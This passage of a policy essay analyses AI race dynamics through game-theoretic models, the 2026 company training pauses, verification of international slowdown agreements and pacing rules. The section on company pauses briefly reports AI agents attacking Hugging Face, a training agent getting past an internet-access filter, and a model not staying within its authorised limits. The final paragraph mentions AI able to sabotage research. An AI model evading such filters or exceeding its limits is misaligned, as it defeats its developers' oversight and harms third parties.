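| Developer goes slowly | 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 |
| Developer goes fast | 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 |

Each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and expect 35 each, though they could have expected 45 each if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it as central to the argument that countries should race, an argument the paper rejects.

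In this example, going slowly is better only if each fast developer adds more than about 34 points of risk. If a fast developer beat a slow one only 60 percent of the time, 15 points would be enough. Two developers can therefore agree that their race is very dangerous and still run it, if speed greatly affects who wins. They also count only their own losses.

### Three models of the race

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team chooses how many precautions to take. A team's speed is its skill minus its precautions, and the fastest team wins. The risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team winning safely. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

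When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety), without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger. Information can too, because teams that know where they stand also know how much safety they must sacrifice to win.

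Those teams choose once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

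Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed and that the risk is the same at any distance above it. The model's formulas then give two cutoffs:

- lower cutoff = (1 − 0.5) × (0.20 − 0.10) = 5 percent a year
- upper cutoff = (1 − 0.5) × 0.20 = 10 percent a year

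If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. They face no dilemma, since both expect higher profits from racing and neither counts the harm to everyone else. Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 5 and 10 percent, the firms may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

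In that middle range, a leader can lose little by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, it loses only about 1.5 percent of its expected profits if its rival keeps racing. If the rival slows down in return, they reach a lasting safe pace. But the leader won't wait if capability is already far above the threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new models, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

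Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency helps, while in the 2016 model information hurts. Teams in the 2016 model can use what they learn only to decide how much to skimp on safety, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to respond when a rival stops cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the present situation, because developers watch one another's releases and adjust their plans.

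In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three racing laboratories into the 18-month model used earlier. Each devotes half its compute to capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, each would devote 0.06 percent of its compute to capability research. They would take 69 months, and the risk would be 6 percent.

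Deciding together, the laboratories would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory in the race would accept it only if the reduction were at least 0.083. Of that 0.083, about 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 0.075 from the hope of winning the prize.

Gan set the strength of competition in the model high enough to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so part of this result is built in. At that strength, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The model shows how much speed would have to matter to explain such a race, but it doesn't establish that speed matters this much. If a head start counted half as much, the laboratories would devote only 8 percent of their compute to capability research, and the risk would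 be 49 percent.

If one laboratory alone cut its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals would slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. That is still a large reduction, but the laboratory that slowed down would be worse off. Gan's formulas imply that its chance of winning would fall from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would drop by about a fifth, even after accounting for the better odds of survival, while each rival's would more than double. Under the common rule, every laboratory's payoff would more than triple.

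This race would also end if every laboratory shared every finding immediately, because none could get ahead. They would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first company to pause training, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its statement *Path to Astra*. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4.6 and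 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1.

A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI continued to publish research, including 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

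Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic to move pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Smaller-scale research continued, and customers had received Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

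Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. WPXI describes METR's November estimate as a comparison with Anthropic's pace a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a three-month delay did then. In Gan's contest, however, a laboratory that finishes six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals still has a 31 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three were level. How much the delay hurts Anthropic depends on how decisive a short lead is, which nobody has measured.

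A longer delay earlier in the year may have done more competitive harm. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Anthropic delayed only the release, not development.

These episodes show that a leading company can stop some of its training for weeks without losing its place at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that a company would do so to reduce a shared danger. In the models, a catastrophe hurts all competitors equally, but OpenAI's agents had caused trouble for OpenAI in particular, followed by investigations and bad publicity, so it had reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint for the common good, though it was short.

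Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated pause (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026).

Amodei also hopes that good practices spread by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In September, for instance, OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Admitting evaluators need not slow a company down, so the pledge is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a pause. thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which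 encourages others to race too.

### How long a country's lead lasts

Governments can impose delays too. The Trump administration's export controls suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026, and officials delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Those measures restricted access to finished models, whereas a national halt to training would also let foreign developers catch up. Amodei estimates that the leading Chinese companies are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

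In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. It improves partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, for example from published methods. The second source dries up as the follower draws near. In a simple version of the model,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d,

where u is the amount learned from the leader divided by the follower's own research when the leader halts, and d is the share of the gap that this learning closes each month. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9, so roughly 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

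Both times are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan inferred the amount of learning from them. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. A follower that had the leader's compute but learned nothing from the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because computing power has grown since the leader was at the same point. By the same formula, a company three months ahead of an equally equipped rival could halt for about two and a half months before the rival caught up. Competing companies in one country could probably pause for less time than a country with a large advantage in chips.

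The next table gives the model's global risk of catastrophe when only the leading country slows down. One of the last two columns assumes that the first country's success in reaching AI that beats top experts ends the danger from both countries. The other assumes that the second country carries on and can still cause a catastrophe.

| Leading country's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
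|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 87% | 97% |

If the follower did not exist, the risk ceiling would lower the risk from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 percent, and the research lag would lower it to 68 percent. But the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent. Both slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can get close and the world then has two very dangerous AI programmes at once. A pause at the start avoids this because the leader uses up its lead while the models are still fairly safe.

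The benefit of pausing nearly disappears if both countries finish, since the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent. The optimistic column assumes that the winner could stop its rival's AI from causing a catastrophe, perhaps with defensive technology, but *Agreements Have a Clock* doesn't show how.

### Keeping a lead or spending it

A government that slows down alone cannot make a rival use the time well. If the rival is less careful, slowing down may let it build superintelligence first and gain whatever military power comes with it. The government that gave up its lead would then have little to bargain with. Stopping only the most careful developers would also leave the others running, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general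 intelligence in 37 countries, including several programmes that were dismissive of safety.

Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is a version of this argument. CBS News reported that President Trump also rejected a slowdown in September, saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

Supporters of restraint reply that a lead improves safety only if someone uses it. Both 12-month pauses in the table start from the same lead, but the one that gives the compute to safety work lowers the risk by 51 points, while the one that gives it to customers lowers it by only 9. A leader that halts also leaves its follower with less to copy. Once the follower in this model catches up, it progresses at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that races to stay ahead may provoke the competition it fears, because racing makes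 an opponent more likely to race.

Better security could make the lead last longer. If the follower learned from the leader at half the assumed rate, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Anthropic's work on protecting its weights and methods could therefore also give the United States more time to pause.

I find the reply convincing for a short, early pause by a country with a clear lead and good security, but it doesn't support an open-ended halt. In the model, even the 12-month pause leaves the leader with no margin by the end, so a leader that misjudged its rival's position could lose the race. A longer pause would require the rival to stop too.

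### Testing the charge of self-interest

Some critics think companies want a slowdown because it would protect their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that established companies would get to write rules that only rich laboratories can afford and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker. The Executive Brief reports that the economist Luis Garicano thinks the leading companies worry about open models because such models threaten their profits. It also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called Anthropic's June proposal "perfectly timed for the IPO".

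Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the pretraining delay, eleven days after they began trading. The rise may not show that investors approved of the delay, because MSCI added the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Tech Trenches makes the better point that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The disclosure makes it likely that a real delay occurred, but it doesn't let outsiders check how long the delay was.

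A company that pauses alone helps its competitors, whereas a rule that stops everyone can preserve the leader's position. Even if the leader benefits, the public doesn't necessarily lose. In Gan's model, the laboratories gain from a common rule mainly because they are more likely to survive, which everyone else would want too.

Prices would be one test of whether a slowdown amounted to collusion. Companies that collude usually restrict supply and charge more, but a limit on research should leave more chips for serving customers and make existing models cheaper. If prices and profit margins rose during a slowdown while the companies had chips to spare, the critics' case would be much stronger. It would also be stronger if the rules imposed heavy costs on small companies far from the frontier, or restricted open models that add little danger.

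Companies could also give an outside evaluator their planned training dates and research budgets before announcing a delay. The evaluator could then check how much work had stopped and how much had moved to other projects. If a company kept to the delay after a rival overtook it, that would be good evidence that protecting its lead was not its only motive.

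## Whether rival states could keep an agreement to slow down

A country that halts alone keeps its lead for about a year in Gan's model, so a longer slowdown requires its rival to join. With the inputs of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if a leading country and its follower race. It falls to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and continue safety research, and to 7 percent if they pause for 24. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 percent even with a 24-month pause. The figures also assume that neither country cheats, though each could gain a lot by cheating in secret.

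### What an agreement has to do

The two governments first have to say exactly what they are giving up. Inspectors can't look for a superintelligence directly, so most proposals restrict something measurable that leads to one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose banning training runs above a set number of calculations, as well as research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limit on training runs harder to check. They believe these bans would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that the political will does not yet exist.

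Each side then has to know where the other's chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to find out. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which could begin immediately but means letting foreigners in. Or the chips could transmit their location, which needs new hardware. A country also has to convince its rival that it has no hidden data centres, which is harder than counting the chips in known ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites and spies without permission, but it needs its rival's consent for inspections and for changes to the chips.

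Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. They could use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre. Tapping the links between chips inside it is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a different design, in which the operator would commit to a record of its work before anyone checks it. Inspectors would then test random samples on computers with no outside connection, and neither side would have to trust chips supplied by the other. If 1 percent of the records concealed forbidden work and the test always recognised it, 300 random checks would have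 a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such record, though checks at declared data centres would not reveal secret ones.

Finally, a government has to discover a breakout early enough to respond before its rival gains a decisive advantage.

### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* works out how much time there is, using a game between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both have agreed to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, and either can secretly break the agreement. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of powerful AI at 4. If both comply or both race, they can expect to share control equally. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore

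- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each
- one advances in secret and succeeds: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the cheat
- one waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the country that waits.

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, which has a payoff of 3.2 against about 2.5 for complying. If monitoring reveals the breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country's payoff is only 1.0, the same as in an open race. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the advantage of cheating, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

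Inspectors discover cheating "in time" if they find the follower's secret programme before it reaches the leader's frozen level. A programme begun at the start of the pause would take 12 months to get there. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster and leaves less time to respond, even though the capability gap looks the same. Inspectors then have to work faster to keep the chance of discovering the programme in time at 32 percent.

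| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Slowest average discovery that still deters cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | No |

Monitoring that finds a breach sooner costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0). At Gan's assumed prices, monitoring that finds a breach after 18 months on average also costs 1.5, so neither country will pay for anything faster. The agreement reaches this limit near month 18.9, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.89 months.

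If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8, when the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the last workable date would be earlier, at month 10.9.

The countries could also promise equal safety research and let inspectors verify it. In the model, this lowers the risk during a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. When Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk, complying becomes more attractive and the agreement can hold until month 25.5.

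A leader has less time to respond to a close rival. With only 4.4 months to respond to a follower that has equal compute, it could never reach an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost, but it could if monitoring cost half as much.

Nobody has measured any of these payoffs or costs, and Gan presents them as illustrations. Some reasonable changes to them drastically alter the result. If racing carries the roughly 80 percent risk that the full model gives, a country that discovers a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research has made a race more survivable. The game also assumes that overtaking the paused leader decides the race. In the full model, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts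 on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The exact dates therefore mean little, but the direction of the effect is more reliable, since a secret programme will move faster if it has more chips.

Deterring a rational government is also a much weaker standard than stopping a breakout. At the 32 percent standard, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. By Gan's formula, to get this chance below 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would have to find a breach within about five months on average, and they would pay for this only if monitoring cost less than three tenths of what Gan assumes.

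### Three designs

Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the two governments act as the group thinks they should. The group's *AI 2040* dates superintelligence to 2030 if they don't intervene and 2040 if they do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could audit. Existing companies would train models there under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that development might take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

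More than two dozen researchers made a simpler proposal in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead produce chips that can only run them. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the proposal, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict the operations that training needs. Developers could also build them to run only approved models.

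Barnett (2026) presents the third design in *The Closing Window*. He builds on the agreement he proposed with Scher and Abecassis and asks what could make it unworkable before governments decide they want it.

| Design | What stops | What continues | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Training above a shared, rising ceiling, then all progress beyond top human experts | Training below the ceiling in audited data centres, and use of models | Pause from 2035 to 2040 |
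| Inference-only chips | Frontier training, and production of chips suited to it | Use of existing models | About 10 years |
| Compute threshold | Large training runs, and research that weakens the threshold | Use of existing models, and small or narrow training runs | Until development is safe |

All three designs rely on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch company makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them, and one German company makes the mirrors inside those machines. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and that buyers of such expensive equipment leave many sales and tax records.

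The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar answer. If a country hid 1.5 percent of its compute, used all of it for capability research and never added to it, it would need about 8 years to make the progress that a full-speed laboratory makes in its first 12 months, and about 15 years to complete the whole 18-month run. But if the hidden stock doubled every six months, the first 12 months of progress would take less than three years. Controlling new chips is therefore more important than finding every old one.

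Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months, or even the 31.8 months, in Gan's model. But the time to respond shrinks in that model only because each country's usable compute keeps growing. If new chips can't train AI models, or if they all go to places where the other side would quickly notice a violation, a secret programme gains much less by waiting.

Better methods are harder to control than chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate, and fewer than 30 at the high one. A fixed limit on compute would soon allow developers to train the models it was meant to prevent. He therefore thinks any slowdown lasting more than a few months would have to restrict research as well. Few people can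 advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly, and a rival might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. These checks would stop working once AI could do the research.

Plan A would make research public so that nobody could hide a breakthrough, but a secret programme could read it too. Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent AI from improving itself by training new models, but existing models running on those chips could still suggest better methods, which anyone with hidden training chips could use during the pause and everyone could use after it.

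Barnett considers it almost impossible to recover from creating a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate the research that leads to one. Training such a model might take 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. Its weights could fit on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. He also considers the development of better methods almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips to many owners would be difficult to reverse, but a government that refuses inspections could still change its mind.

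Since nobody knows where the point of no return is, Barnett wants governments to prepare now. They could require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He says these steps would have few downsides and would not commit anyone to a halt. But encouraging customers to rent would also strengthen the few companies that own large data centres, so it might have more downsides than he suggests.

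Some critics of Plan A called its chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that charge. The charge seems weak while dangerous training needs a building full of specialised chips, because the rules would apply to a few large companies. It would be much stronger if a university's computers were enough. The first *Astral Codex Ten* post concedes that completely stopping the trend towards training with less hardware might take measures that look authoritarian, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish within a decade or two.

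### What nuclear inspectors could count

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while each expected the other to cheat. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites, which could photograph missile silos and submarines in port. Moscow had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, and accepted regular visits to missile sites only in the late 1980s. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile but learned little else about them, because covers hid their design.

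Data centres, like missile silos, are large and visible from above. Network taps and random samples would let inspectors confirm that no forbidden training had taken place, without revealing how a company builds its models.

Hiding a small amount matters more with AI than with nuclear weapons, however. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. A country that hid another 1.5 percent would have had 23 more, which would not have let it win a nuclear war. With AI, 1.5 percent of the chips might eventually be enough to produce a system the agreement forbids. Newly published methods also make the same chips several times more effective each year, while a warhead's power stays the same.

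Governments have good reasons to resist inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns where a military data centre is and how it gets its power also learns how to attack it. Governments also fear theft. In testimony to a US government commission, Lohn (2026) says China may want to steal model weights, training methods or chips. He adds that the leading American companies know of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes the companies even more attractive to spies.

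Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but not lost secrets. If each country regarded the exposure of its data centres as a loss of 0.5, a third of what it gains from cooperating, then by Gan's formula it would fund less monitoring, and the agreement could hold only until about month 6 instead of month 18.9. Inspection methods that reveal less could therefore extend an agreement as much as cheaper methods could. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that near-term research and government action could reduce both the cost and the security concerns.

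An agreement can fail even with good inspections. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Quarrels over Taiwan or trade could end an AI agreement in the same way. It could also collapse more suddenly, because both countries would still have the chips and could resume training at once.

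### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries might restrain each other without a treaty. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the doctrine that nuclear war would destroy both sides. A rival might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and ultimately bomb the data centre. To make the threat safer, they propose that states build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance which acts would lead to which response.

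Sabotage could help enforce an agreement, at least for now. A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months. Threatening sabotage may also be more believable than threatening to restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Barnett thinks enforcing an agreement might require military force in extreme cases. Plan A has a milder version, in which each side's newest computers are located where the other could reach them.

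The main objection is that such threats make conflict more likely. A government would have to rely on uncertain intelligence when deciding whether to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is secretly building a forbidden system. Intelligence agencies would detect a real project 80 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. The chance of a real alarm in any year is then 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. About three alarms in four would be false, so a country that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an innocent rival. That rival might retaliate, or might strike first if it expected an attack.

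A country that fears attack also has reason to bury its data centres or spread its training over many small sites, which would make the threat of attack less effective and the chips harder to count. Inspections under an agreement could reduce false alarms, so the threat seems less dangerous as a last resort behind an agreement than as a substitute for one. Even then, an attack that disabled a data centre for a few months would delay the rival only by about that long.

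### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay had called for pacing but also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. Beijing dismissed this as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that such talk and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

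The United States and China nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November. By early December, neither government appeared to have accepted a binding limit on the pace of AI development.

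China's objection is valid for some proposals. A pause that froze both countries where they are would keep China behind, so it might see the offer as a way to preserve American dominance. In Gan's game, if the leader expected 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, and the same share under the agreement, the follower would gain less by complying, and the agreement would fail after month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60 percent, it would fail after month 2.9. Plan A offers China better terms, since both countries would advance under the same ceiling and everyone could use the resulting models. Its designers expect China to agree partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. The same terms would require the United States to give up its lead, which Trump has said he wants to keep.

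The two countries may also want different things from AI. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than aim for artificial general intelligence. If so, China would lose less than Americans tend to assume from a limit on frontier training that left existing models in use. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Those sales would add to the number of chips that any later agreement had to count.

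One government could act before the other agreed to anything. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States set its own limit on risk, tighten it if China adopts similar rules and loosen it if China speeds up. Barnett proposes that the two countries exchange the locations of their major data centres. Before it stopped any training, each country could check the other's list against its own satellite images to find out whether the other had been honest.

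## Who would set the pace, and who would end a pause

Whether one government acts alone or several sign an agreement, somebody has to measure how capable and how dangerous AI systems are, and somebody needs the authority to stop a company's work. Everyone involved also needs to know what would allow that work to restart. The 2026 proposals are fairly detailed about measurement, vaguer about authority, and include little about restarting.

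### What inspectors would have to see

The AI Futures Project would start with a pause, the easiest rule to enforce, as a stopgap until the government can enforce either minimum compute shares or a lag on the models used for research. It hopes to end with a cap on each company's monthly risk. The table compares these four options with three ideas from the companies: Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait, his capability thresholds, and the limits on superintelligence that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day.

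| Instrument | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | No frontier training | When it ends | Whether any chips do other work |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Compute left for capability research | How much progress that compute produces | Who uses the chips, and what the safety teams publish |
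| Nine-month lag on models used for research | Age of the AI that helps to build AI | How fast research goes with an older model | The purpose of each model's work |
| Monthly risk cap | Estimated danger from each company | Speed, and whether the estimate is right | Training plans, safeguards and incidents |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Shortest time before a new model helps to build the next | Size of each step | When training ended, and the purpose of later work |
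| Capability thresholds | Ability allowed before safeguards improve | How long the improvement takes | Tests of unreleased models |
| Limits relative to people | How far AI may exceed human ability | Where the limits lie and who enforces them | A measure of ability that works for every company |

A minimum share for customers would be harder to check than it looks, because a company could let an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. The chips would be serving a customer and helping to train the next model at the same time. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. It also wants auditors to have the same access as a privileged employee, and whistleblowers to be protected.

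The group would require companies to publish the code and results of all work done on the safety share of their chips, to try to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used those chips to improve its products would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their real production code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

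A minimum share also affects who gives up chips for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the extra chips from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking them from customers reduces services now, while taking them from research delays better models. In Gan's scenario, a plan that takes chips only from customers, mostly early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the development period, and no capability arrives late. The best rule Gan tested with the same total loss to customers could also cut capability research, but it lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more.

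The answer changes if a company already uses most of its compute for research, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan puts the turning point at a research share of 64 percent, and cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier laboratory, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers would roughly reverse that company's present split between customers and other uses.

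A lag on research models requires inspectors to judge what each model is doing. If the rule exempts safety research, it must again be separated from other research. Unlike the compute shares, the lag has the advantage of delaying when an AI becomes able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

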